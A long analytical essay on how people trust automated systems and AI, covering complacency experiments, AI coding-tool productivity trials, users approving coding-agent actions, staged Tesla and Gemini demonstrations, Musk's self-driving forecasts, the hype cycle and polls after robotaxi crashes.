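That comparison may make the aid look worse than it is, because it covers only the events the aid missed. Suppose an aid flags 95% of all events and its users act on every flag. They would miss 41% of the remaining 5%, or about 2% of the total, slightly less than the 3% that people miss without an aid. If the aid flagged only 90%, its users would miss about 4% and do worse than people without one. A complacent user of a good aid can therefore be safer than a vigilant person without one, but only if the aid is that good, which the user can't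 easily find out by using it.

Checking less also means that users miss more errors. Suppose an AI assistant makes an error in one task out of 50. Over 500 tasks, a user who checks every task will find about ten errors. A user who checks one in five will find about two and, if they count the unchecked tasks as successes, will estimate the error rate at one in 250, a fifth of the true rate. This applies only to errors that are easy to miss without checking, not to obvious ones such as a car crash.

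In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had 70 people look for potholes with a simulated drone. At each of 24 checkpoints, participants could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a storm, when participants who examined the pictures themselves were right 79% of the time. A gauge on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout, but participants never learned whether any particular inspection was correct.

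Volunteers who began in good weather inspected 23% of the checkpoints by hand, and only 28% when the storm came, despite the gauge. Another group began in a storm, inspected 32% by hand once the weather cleared, and inspected 63% when the storm returned. The groups had only 17 and 21 members, but the contrast suggests that a good start makes people slow to react when a system gets worse.

Making drivers watch the road doesn't always prevent crashes either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a very reliable automated car on a test track. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, and the automation did not respond. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

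Phone use is the more familiar problem. The safety operator of an Uber test car was looking at her phone before the car killed a pedestrian in 2018. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze could catch that, but it couldn't detect that a driver who looked attentive had no intention of braking.

Some people keep relying on a machine they have just seen fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 volunteers through a building, and it guided half of them badly. A few minutes later, the researchers set off a smoke alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot, so its earlier mistakes made no visible difference. The volunteers may have guessed that the researchers wouldn't endanger them, which makes the result weaker evidence of how people would behave in a real fire.

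### Developers who felt faster

Users can also misjudge how much a tool helps them, even when they use it every day. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial carried out for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each task.

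The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI than without it.

None of the developers could see this from their own work, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. A developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it. The result also had a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39% longer, so it is stronger evidence that the tasks took longer than of how much longer they took.

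The tools have since improved. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new developers. The original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, although the range of uncertainty for both estimates included a 9% slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part at all. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

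The missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI helped most, so METR thinks the true gain is larger. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. Developers who feel faster in 2026 may therefore be right, but feeling faster isn't good evidence, since the 2025 developers felt faster too. Developers' growing reliance on AI has also made the gain harder to measure, because a trial needs people willing to work without it.

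A developer's own speed can also be a poor guide to how AI tools affect everyone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes records the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted into May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request (a proposed change to shared code) grew several times faster. These records can't prove that AI caused the increases. If it did, the person writing the code benefited, while reviewers and later users dealt with much of the extra work and many of the faults.

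### Approving what an agent does

AI agents can act as well as suggest actions, so their users have to decide which actions to check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, new users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. They grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models weren't the only reason.

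Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* takes this as a sign that users learn when to step in. On this view, experienced users still supervise the agent, but they monitor its work overall instead of checking every action beforehand.

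That may be right, but interruptions would probably rise anyway. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they stop approving each action, interrupting is the only way to stop a bad one. The 9% figure also doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes users caught. Anthropic points out that some of the shift may just be people changing a default setting to suit themselves once they know the product.

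Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has more direct evidence about the old prompts. Users approved 97% of them but rejected 39% of the agent's longer plans. Neither figure shows much about vigilance, because most commands are probably safe, so approving them is usually correct, and people can reject a plan because they dislike the design.

A better test is to plant a danger and see whether users refuse it. A research firm hired 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

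Over 80% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so wearing down over a long session can't explain most of the failure, although the later drop looks like complacency. The testers may have brought a habit of approving commands from other work, failed to recognise the danger, or cared little about a test environment that wasn't theirs. Anthropic was also arguing for its own decision to replace the prompts with an automated check by default. An independent test on people's own projects would be more convincing.

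Even so, the result helps explain why a sensible user might stop reading the prompts. Let p be the chance that a command is dangerous, d the chance that reading the prompt catches the danger, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of reading. Reading is worthwhile when pdL > c. If reading costs 20 cents of a developer's time and a disaster costs $10,000, a reader who catches 17% of dangers should read the prompts when more than one command in 8,500 is dangerous. For a reader who catches only 5%, the threshold is one in 2,500. The user could raise d by reading more carefully, but that would also raise c for each of the dozens of prompts that appear every day.

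Code review provides a longer record of the same change. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. From the earliest tenth to the latest, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while inline comments (remarks attached to particular lines) fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over much of the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

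Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than growing, well-founded trust. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned that the agents were good would approve more code but keep inspecting it as closely. The comment counts don't support that argument very well. Reviewers mostly write comments when they want something changed, so more approvals should mean fewer comments whatever the cause. The share of reviews that didn't end in approval fell from 72.1% to 57.6%, a 20% drop that is nearly as large as the 22% drop in comments. If approvals came with no comments, reviewers wrote about 1.4 comments per unapproved pull request at both the start and the end.

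The number of words in the comments fell somewhat more, by 28%, so effort may really have declined a little. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also finds that approval rises with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers were just responding to better agents, but it isn't conclusive, because reviewers who learn from experience that an agent is reliable would show the same pattern. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they couldn't tell deserved approval from careless approval.

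The evidence of complacency is strongest for single-command prompts, because people in the planted test approved something they should have refused. Users who switch those prompts off may lose very little protection. It is unknown whether watching and interrupting protects them any better. To find out, researchers would have to plant dangerous actions in experienced users' sessions and count how many the users stop in time.

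### When people abandon a system instead

Other experiments seem to show the opposite of complacency. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on forecasts made by either a statistical model or a human. People who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make errors, were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. This was true even when they had seen it do better than the human.

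Losing trust after an error can be reasonable, since one failure can outweigh a year of successes. The mistake was to judge the model against perfection instead of against the human alternative, who erred more. A passenger who gives up robotaxis after one bad trip might be making the same mistake if they drive worse than the robotaxi does.

A bad start also does lasting damage to trust. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had volunteers pick out the dominant colour in a display 300 times with the help of an automated adviser. When the adviser's accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, trust started high and fell with it. When accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, trust still fell. Only volunteers whose adviser started at 70% trusted it more as it improved. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is reliable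 enough.

People's stated trust can change faster than their behavior. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 students ten clips of an automated car that either always succeeded or always failed. The students then watched 20 more clips, in which the car succeeded 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. Their trust ratings followed the car's accuracy regardless of which clips they had seen first. Their decisions about taking over depended on the first ten clips and didn't respond measurably to accuracy.

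The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem that the students learned how often the car failed. The students gave a rating after every clip, and their trust dropped after a failure and recovered after the next success. Six failures would therefore lower the average more than one would, even if no student had learned the failure rate.

The experiments suggest that people lose trust when errors are frequent and easy to see, especially if they come early. People also give up on a system sooner when they have an alternative. Dietvorst's volunteers saw the model make frequent errors and could bet on a human instead, though the errors may not have come early. Complacency is more likely when a system works well at first and its errors are rare, harmless or hidden. The drone users had a good start and never learned which inspections were wrong, and the simulator drivers' malfunctions ended safely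 at the roadside. The evacuation robot doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since people followed it even though its errors were early and obvious. The alarm and smoke may have made them look for any guidance to the exit.

Neither response is fixed. In Okamura and Yamada's experiment, some users who relied on the drone in a storm got a short message that their choice might not be a good idea. Among users who had started in good weather, manual inspection rose from 19% to 50% when the storm came if they got the message, and from 23% to 28% if they didn't. A designer can add such a warning only if the system can detect that it has become less reliable than its user, which is difficult for a car that has failed to detect a stopped truck.

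Most laboratory systems fail between one time in 20 and one time in two, because an experiment with realistic failure rates would need thousands of trials. If a car failed once in 10,000 trips, 95% of its users would see no failure in a year, while the other 5% would see one and might stop using the car. If another car failed ten times as often, 39% of its users would see a failure. If everyone who saw a failure stopped using their car, the remaining users of both cars would have seen none, and a survey of regular users couldn't show which car fails more often.

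## What demonstrations and missed deadlines do to belief

Many people with an opinion about an automated system have never used it. They have watched a video of it working or heard its maker say when it will be ready. Videos and launch dates come from people who want the system to succeed, and neither reveals much about how often it fails.

A demonstration shows that success is possible under conditions the maker chose. Suppose a car completes a difficult route 30% of the time, and its maker films ten attempts. The chance of at least one successful run is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. A car that completes the route 99% of the time would be almost certain to produce one too, so seeing only the best run barely helps a viewer tell the two cars apart.

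The same footage would be much stronger evidence if the maker had promised to film a single attempt and publish it whatever happened. One clean run would then favour the better car by 3.3 to 1 (0.99/0.3), and ten clean runs out of ten would favour it by about 150,000 to 1. Viewers rarely know how many attempts there were, so they can't tell how strong the evidence is.

### Tests and displays

The sociologist Harry Collins drew a related distinction between experiments and displays in a 1988 paper, *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*. Nobody is sure of an experiment's outcome beforehand, and experts may argue afterwards about what it means. In a display, a skilled team repeats something it already knows how to do in order to convince an audience.

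One of his examples is a train crash staged in 1984 by the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran nuclear power stations in England and Wales. In front of television cameras, the board drove a train at 100 mph into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived. The board's engineers had already satisfied themselves that it would, so they learned little from the crash, but to viewers it looked like a very severe test. Greenpeace objected that the board had chosen favourable conditions.

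Collins compared this with an American crash later that year. Aviation officials flew an empty airliner into the ground by remote control to test a fuel additive meant to prevent fireballs, and the plane burst into flames. Television viewers saw a plain failure, but the plane had come down at the wrong angle, so specialists could still argue about what the fire proved.

In an interview with Physics Today, Collins summed up the pattern as "distance lends enchantment". The further people are from the work, the more clearly right or wrong it looks to them. He was talking about science, but the idea fits product demonstrations well. The engineers know about the failed attempts and the preparation, while the audience sees one smooth run. Distance can also make a system look clearly bad, as it may to someone who knows robotaxis only from news of their crashes.

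### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through side streets, along a highway and into a parking lot. The man in the driver's seat never takes the wheel during the almost four-minute video (Fortune, 2023). According to the opening caption, "The car is driving itself" and he is there only for legal reasons.

The details of how Tesla made the video came out more than six years later. Jin (2023), in *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, reports the July 2022 testimony of Ashok Elluswamy, then director of Autopilot software, who later told investors about Tesla's 380,000 clean robotaxi miles. Lawyers were questioning him about a 2018 Tesla crash that killed Walter Huang, an Apple engineer.

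Elluswamy testified that the car followed a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, and that the team had used 3D mapping for the route. Drivers had taken control during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking with nobody in it, a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot. In the video, the car also stops at a red light and starts again when it turns green, which the system on sale couldn't do.

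The car may not have used general-purpose software for some of the drive. *Musk's role in controversial Tesla Autopilot video exposed* (Hunter, 2023) cites an email, obtained by Bloomberg, in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told the team it was "fine to hardcode" parts of the drive because Tesla would replace them with production code later. Hardcoding means writing instructions for one particular situation. A hardcoded drive shows that engineers can prepare a car for a route, but it is poor evidence that the car could handle a street they hadn't prepared for. The video is therefore weaker evidence of the car's ability than the best of ten honest attempts would have been.

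Tesla didn't answer Jin's request for comment. Elluswamy said in defence that the team meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy in 2016. That would fairly describe a concept film, but Tesla didn't present the video as one. The caption is in the present tense, and The Star's *Musk oversaw video that exaggerated Tesla’s self-driving capabilities* (2023) reports that Musk dictated the opening text. He also promoted the video on Twitter with the words "no human input at all". Tesla did tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so a careful owner got contradictory messages from the company.

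That same month, Tesla said every new car would have the hardware needed for full self-driving. Ten years later, Tesla had told owners of cars with its HW3 computer, introduced in 2019, that their cars couldn't support unsupervised driving, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. Some of these owners had already paid for Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driver-assistance software Tesla sells as an upgrade.

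No one knows how many drivers the video persuaded to trust their cars too much. In the Huang case, the NTSB blamed the driver's distraction, the limits of Autopilot and Tesla's poor monitoring of drivers. The lawyer for Huang's widow called it "obviously misleading" to show the video without a disclaimer, which seems right whether or not Huang saw it.

### Google's 2023 video

Google launched its Gemini AI model in December 2023 with a video in which an AI voice comments as a person draws, plays games and does tricks on a table. The model seems to be watching and listening live, but Google had given it still images and typed text. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* compares several scenes with how Google made them.

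In one scene of Google's Gemini demonstration, a person squeezes a rubber duck, and Gemini seems to work out from the squeak what it is made of. Google had shown the model a photograph and typed that the duck squeaked when squeezed. In another scene, Gemini seems to follow a ball under three moving cups. Chen (2023) explains in *How it's Made*, Google's own account, that Google first gave the model written instructions and two worked examples of a swap, each with the correct answer. The model then had to work out a third swap from pictures.

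Chen admits that the model "won't always get this challenge right" and that swapping two empty cups sometimes caused it to make mistakes. A viewer deciding whether to rely on the model would want to know how often it fails, but neither the video nor Chen's account gives a number.

The map game differs most from what viewers saw. In the video, the person asks Gemini for a game idea, and it apparently invents one in which players guess a country from clues. Chen's account shows that Google typed in the rules and gave examples of right and wrong guesses. The model then wrote a good clue about kangaroos and koalas and recognised Australia when a hand pointed to it, which was impressive in 2023 even with that help.

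Google maintained that it had done nothing wrong. Its vice president Sissie Hsiao told a conference that "the video is completely real", according to Fortune (2023). She said the prompts and responses were real and that Google had shortened some parts. Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead the Gemini project, gave an answer close to Elluswamy's, saying the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" (The Decoder, *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo*, 2023).

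The video could mislead even if every response in it is real. Recognising a squeak in a recording is a different task from reading the word "squeaks". Hsiao's claim about the prompts is also hard to reconcile with the map game, although Chen describes only some of the prompts and Google may have used others.

Google was much more open than Tesla. It published Chen's account on the same day as the video, and the video's description said the responses had been sped up, so a sceptical viewer could have found out the truth within an hour. But most people who watch a short video probably don't read a technical blog post about it.

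The National Advertising Division, which reviews American advertising as part of an industry self-regulation programme, later asked whether the video accurately showed the model's performance and speed. Nine months after the launch, Google agreed to keep the video out of search results, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). The video stayed available beside the explanation, and the division closed the case without ruling on whether the claims were misleading.

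### Test scores that depend on the conditions

Independent tests avoid the worst of these problems because the tester chooses the tasks and counts the failures. But a single headline score can still mislead people about reliability.

METR, which ran the trial of AI coding tools described earlier, also measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% horizon. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error running from under two hours to over 20 hours. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes.

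The gap is so large because the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve in which each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by a constant. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes about 3.4 doublings, and the odds fall from 4 to 1 (80%) to even (50%), so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.5. Following the same curve towards shorter tasks gives:

| Success rate | Odds | Task length |
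|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | About 7 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | About 7 seconds |

The last row isn't a real measurement, because few of the tasks are that short and a handful of faulty ones would distort the curve at that end. Newer models also have much longer horizons, but someone who hears "nearly five hours" and plans to leave the model unchecked for an afternoon has misunderstood the number. The model fails half of the tasks of that length.

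The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules players have to work out for themselves, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

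Both scores are legitimate, and ARC Prize published the conditions for each. A business that would use Astra with OpenAI's features has good reason to look at the higher score, but comparing Astra with a rival's model requires the lower one. It would be a mistake to quote 99.9% as though it applied under all conditions. Neither score measures the failure rate for office work, which has different tasks and penalties for error.

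### Musk's forecasts

A company can also promise a date. Musk has been forecasting self-driving cars since at least 2015, in interviews, at Tesla events and on earnings calls. The table compares some of his best-known forecasts with what Tesla had delivered.

| Date of forecast | What Musk expected | What Tesla had delivered by then |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Driver assistance only |
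| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | No robotaxis; a small group of customers was trying out supervised city driving |
| January 2022 | He would be "shocked" if the cars weren't driving themselves more safely than a human that year | FSD on sale across North America, with the driver still required to supervise |
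| January 2025 | A paid driverless service in Austin in June 2025 | A launch in June, with a safety monitor in each car |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to about half the US population by the end of the year | Service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with staff in the cars |
| January 2026 | Robotaxis "widespread" in the US by the end of the year | Eight cities by early December |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027 | Deadline still to come |

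Musk made the January 2026 forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he also called self-driving "essentially a solved problem", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says Self-Driving Cars Is ‘Essentially Solved’ In US*. He repeated the forecast in May. By then Tesla had robotaxis in Austin, Dallas and Houston. TradingPedia's *Musk Plans Fast US Expansion of Tesla Driverless Fleet* (2026) reports that Reuters reporters who tried them faced long waits and sometimes found no car available.

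"Widespread" is a vague word, and a generous reading might include eight cities. Driverless mileage grew fast. Freedom Bunker's *‘SpaceX Merger Not Guaranteed’* (2026) relays a count by Gene Munster, a fund manager who invests in Tesla, of over 10 million driverless miles by 3 December, up from 2 million at the end of September. But the cars covered only part of each city. UA.News reports that in October they kept mainly to low-speed routes and avoided most highways.

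Musk made the latest forecast at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December. According to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026), he said he was 99% confident that the software would work everywhere. He also said he would be "shocked" if it did not work worldwide in 2027, repeating a word he had used in his 2022 forecast almost five years earlier.

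A listener who knew only his record could use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another success at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n attempts. Six of the forecasts in the table had a clear measure of success and a deadline that has passed. The rule gives 25% if the Austin launch counts as a success despite the monitors, and 12.5% if it doesn't. This estimate is crude and may be too low, because the famous forecasts may be the worst ones and Tesla's technology is much better than it was in 2015. But the new forecast covers the whole world, which is much harder to achieve than a launch in Austin.

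The forecast is also hard to check because Musk said availability would depend on regulators, as dpa's *Musk* (2026) reports. If Tesla's cars still need a driver in Germany at the end of 2027, he could say the software works there and the authorities are holding it back. Regulators can cause delays, but nobody could then test the claim about the software by looking at where the cars drive.

Tesla's more detailed plans are less ambitious. In October Elluswamy said customers' own cars might be able to drive unsupervised in the US from the second quarter of 2027, but only in areas where Tesla already runs robotaxis. At the December meeting, Musk became much more cautious when a shareholder asked about buying a Cybercab. He said giving everyone on the internet the tools to move a stuck car remotely would be dangerous, and that "we have to be careful about the expansion." The plans for customers'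 cars and Cybercab sales are probably a better guide to what Tesla's managers expect, because the managers have to act on them.

A missed date should make people trust the forecaster's next date less, and perhaps make them think the problem is harder than they had supposed. It is very little evidence of how safely the existing cars drive. Meeting a date can be just as uninformative about safety, since Tesla met its June 2025 date by putting human safety monitors in the cars.

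Investors' reactions to Musk's forecasts are hard to interpret. After the Davos remarks, Tesla shares were up 2%, and Asianet Newsable reports that messages from small investors on Stocktwits had turned bullish over the previous day. But Tesla's count of miles driven without a safety employee starts on the same day, so investors may have been reacting to the cars rather than the forecast. On the day of the 99% forecast, the shares slipped 0.43% in after-hours trading. Investors may have ignored that forecast or already believed it.

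### Promises that create obligations

The sociology of expectations is the study of how claims about a technology's future affect what people do now. It explains why a company might keep making forecasts after so many have failed.

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has yet shown its practical value and the work still needs money. Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017) notes that an article co-written by Harro van Lente, one of the field's founders, calls expectations "performative". The word means that they help bring about the future they describe by attracting the investors and other allies a project needs.

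Support then creates obligations. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that people turn promises into requirements. Once a company has taken money for a future product, its backers expect progress towards it, and its engineers have to work to that goal. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) likewise describes how shared expectations bind the people involved to each other. If the product is late, admitting that it may never come would threaten everything people have committed to it, while setting a new date protects those commitments for another year.

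Tesla fits this account well. It has 1.7 million paying FSD customers, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*, and some of them paid for a capability their cars don't have. Musk told one HW3 owner at the December meeting that he could transfer his purchase to a new car at a discount. Tesla has also stopped making its Model S and Model X while it starts production of the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and so is useless outside the areas where the software can drive it. Shareholders are committed too, since Ehsan puts the company's value at $1.68 trillion, or about 196 times the earnings analysts expect for 2027.

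None of this proves that Musk makes forecasts to protect the share price. He may simply be an optimist, which would produce the same record. The theory also comes largely from case studies of technologies that attracted a lot of excitement, so it is more useful for explaining how commitments form than for predicting when they will break.

### The hype cycle

The best-known prediction about broken promises is the hype cycle, a curve from the research and advisory firm Gartner. On this curve, expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb gradually to a plateau as the technology becomes useful. Gartner has charted technologies along this curve since the 1990s.

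The early part of the curve has more support than the recovery. The Expectations Network's *About the network*, from a group of researchers founded in 2002, describes early hype as "often vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts of emerging technologies since 2000, which covered more than 200 technologies. Over 50 appeared in only one year, and he found that only a handful had moved along the curve roughly as it predicts.

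Academic researchers have found much the same. Also in 2016, Dedehayir and Steinert compared the model with Gartner's own data and found that the two often didn't match. In 2013 van Lente and two colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and concluded that the shape of hype varied greatly among the three. They thought a field withstands disappointment better if people still believe in its broader goals after particular projects fail.

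The curve is also very hard to refute. It doesn't fix how long each stage lasts, and "expectations" could mean press coverage, investment or survey answers, which may not move together. People also notice the pattern in technologies that recovered. Driverless cars seem to fit it well, with great excitement in the mid-2010s, closures a few years later and rapid growth by 2026. But many technologies never recover, so the curve gives investors no reason to expect that one in the trough will.

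### Why Argo AI closed

Argo AI was one of the companies that closed. In 2017 Ford, which then expected to bring Level 4 cars to market by 2021, announced a $1 billion investment in the Pittsburgh company. Volkswagen later became the other main backer. In May 2022 Argo began carrying its own employees in cars with nobody at the wheel in Miami and Austin. That October its backers withdrew and it shut down.

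Ford explained the decision in its third-quarter 2022 results, which included a $2.7 billion write-down of its investment in Argo. Argo had failed to attract new investors. Chief executive Jim Farley said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and that Ford might not need to develop the technology itself. Ford moved its spending to driver assistance, which it could sell much sooner.

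Delays like Argo's were common. Waymo said in 2018 that it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguars over the first two years of production, enough to provide a million trips a day. In December 2026 it was providing a little over 500,000 trips a week, according to dpa, or about a fourteenth of that rate. Tesla's delays were even longer than Waymo's.

The main difference was probably how each company funded the wait. Ehsan points out that Alphabet funds Waymo from the profits of its search and cloud businesses. Tesla sells cars and an unfinished version of its self-driving product to customers who supervise it. Argo had very little income of its own and depended on two carmakers with other uses for the money.

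Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a driverless service would be worth $20 billion on the day it succeeds, with a 30% chance of success, and development costs $1 billion a year until then. At a 10% discount rate:

| Situation | Expected value today | Cost of getting there | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready in three years | $4.5 billion | $2.5 billion | +$2.0 billion |
| Ready in seven years | $3.1 billion | $4.9 billion | −$1.8 billion |
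| Ready in seven years, with sales covering 70% of the cost | $3.1 billion | $1.5 billion | +$1.6 billion |

A four-year delay makes the project a bad investment for a backer who has to pay the full cost, but not for a company that can sell a partial version in the meantime. This can be true even if both agree about the technology and the date. A company as large as Alphabet can also afford to continue if its own estimate of the project's value turns slightly negative for a year or two.

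Shareholders' patience also matters. Most of Tesla's market value rests on profits expected many years from now, so another year's delay lowers it only slightly, and Tesla can raise money by selling shares. Argo had no public shareholders and had to persuade a few large companies to keep paying. Farley could believe in driverless cars in general and still close Argo, which is the situation van Lente and his colleagues describe. Other companies kept working on driverless cars.

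Argo's closure and Tesla's survival are equally poor evidence of how well either company's cars drove. The driverless-car companies still operating in 2026 are the ones that found someone to pay for the delays. Anyone who judges the industry's promises by those survivors will underestimate how dangerous delays were to a company.

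## How public opinion responds to incidents

Most people have no money in driverless cars and have never ridden in one, so they may think about them only when one crashes. Crashes seem to make the public more afraid, but not every time. Fear was already widespread before March 2018, and it rose after two fatal crashes that month. It didn't rise after a crash in October 2023 that led to the robotaxi company Cruise losing its California permits.

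### The deaths of March 2018

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, and Walter Huang died in a crash in his Tesla later that month. AAA, the American motoring organisation, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The share who said yes rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% after the crashes, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). AAA's recent surveys each have a margin of error of a little over four points, so the margin for the difference between two of them is about six points. If the earlier surveys had similar margins, sampling error is unlikely to explain a ten-point rise.

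The crashes are the obvious explanation for the rise in fear from 63% in late 2017 to 73% after the deaths, but they may not account for all of it. Early in 2017, 78% had been afraid, according to Fortune (2017), so fear was lower after the deaths than it had been a year before. If the 63% was unusually low by chance, some of the rise would have happened without any crash. AAA also had no comparison group of similar people who hadn't heard the news.

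Opinion on Twitter seemed to change much more. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) analysed over 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crashes. Negative tweets about self-driving or autonomous technology rose from 14% to 46%.

Those are percentages of tweets, though, and different people may have been tweeting after the crashes. Suppose there were 100 tweets before the crashes, 14 of them negative. If 59 more people then tweeted about the deaths, and the software scored all 59 tweets as negative, the negative share would reach 46% without anyone having changed their mind. Software that scores wording could easily rate a plain report of a death as negative. The study also stops after 15 days, so it can't show whether the mood lasted.

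AAA's next survey, in early 2019, found that 71% of drivers were still afraid, which AAA (2019) describes as similar to April 2018. Fear had therefore stayed high for most of a year, but it is unclear whether people were still thinking about the 2018 crashes or had heard newer bad news.

### Do later changes follow incidents?

The table shows AAA's results since 2017. An asterisk marks a figure calculated by subtracting the other two from 100%, and a dash marks a missing figure.

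| Survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | 4% | 19% |
| Late 2017 | 63% | – | – |
| April 2018 | 73% | – | – |
| Early 2019 | 71% | – | – |
| Early 2020 | 60%* | 28% | 12% |
| Early 2021 | 54% | 32% | 14%* |
| Early 2022 | 55% | 30%* | 15% |
| January 2023 | 68% | – | – |
| Early 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 26%* | 13% |

Fear seems to fade between 2019 and 2021, which is consistent with people forgetting the crashes, but trust didn't grow. It fell from 19% in early 2017 (Automotive Fleet, *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars*, 2017) to 12% in 2020 (AASHTO Journal, *AAA*). The share who were unsure changed more, rising from 4% to 28% over the same period. AAA probably changed how it asked the question or offered "unsure" more prominently, and some people who would once have said they were afraid chose that instead. The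 pandemic may also have influenced the answers, because it led to more discussion of driverless vehicles (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2022).

The 13-point jump between 2022 and 2023 is too large to be sampling error, and no single crash explains it. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, said AAA hadn't expected the jump but that it wasn't entirely surprising, given the high-profile crashes caused by over-reliance on current vehicle technology. Those crashes involved driver assistance, while the survey question was about self-driving cars. Brannon may be right that the crashes made people more afraid of self-driving cars, but he offered this explanation after seeing the result, and the survey can't test it.

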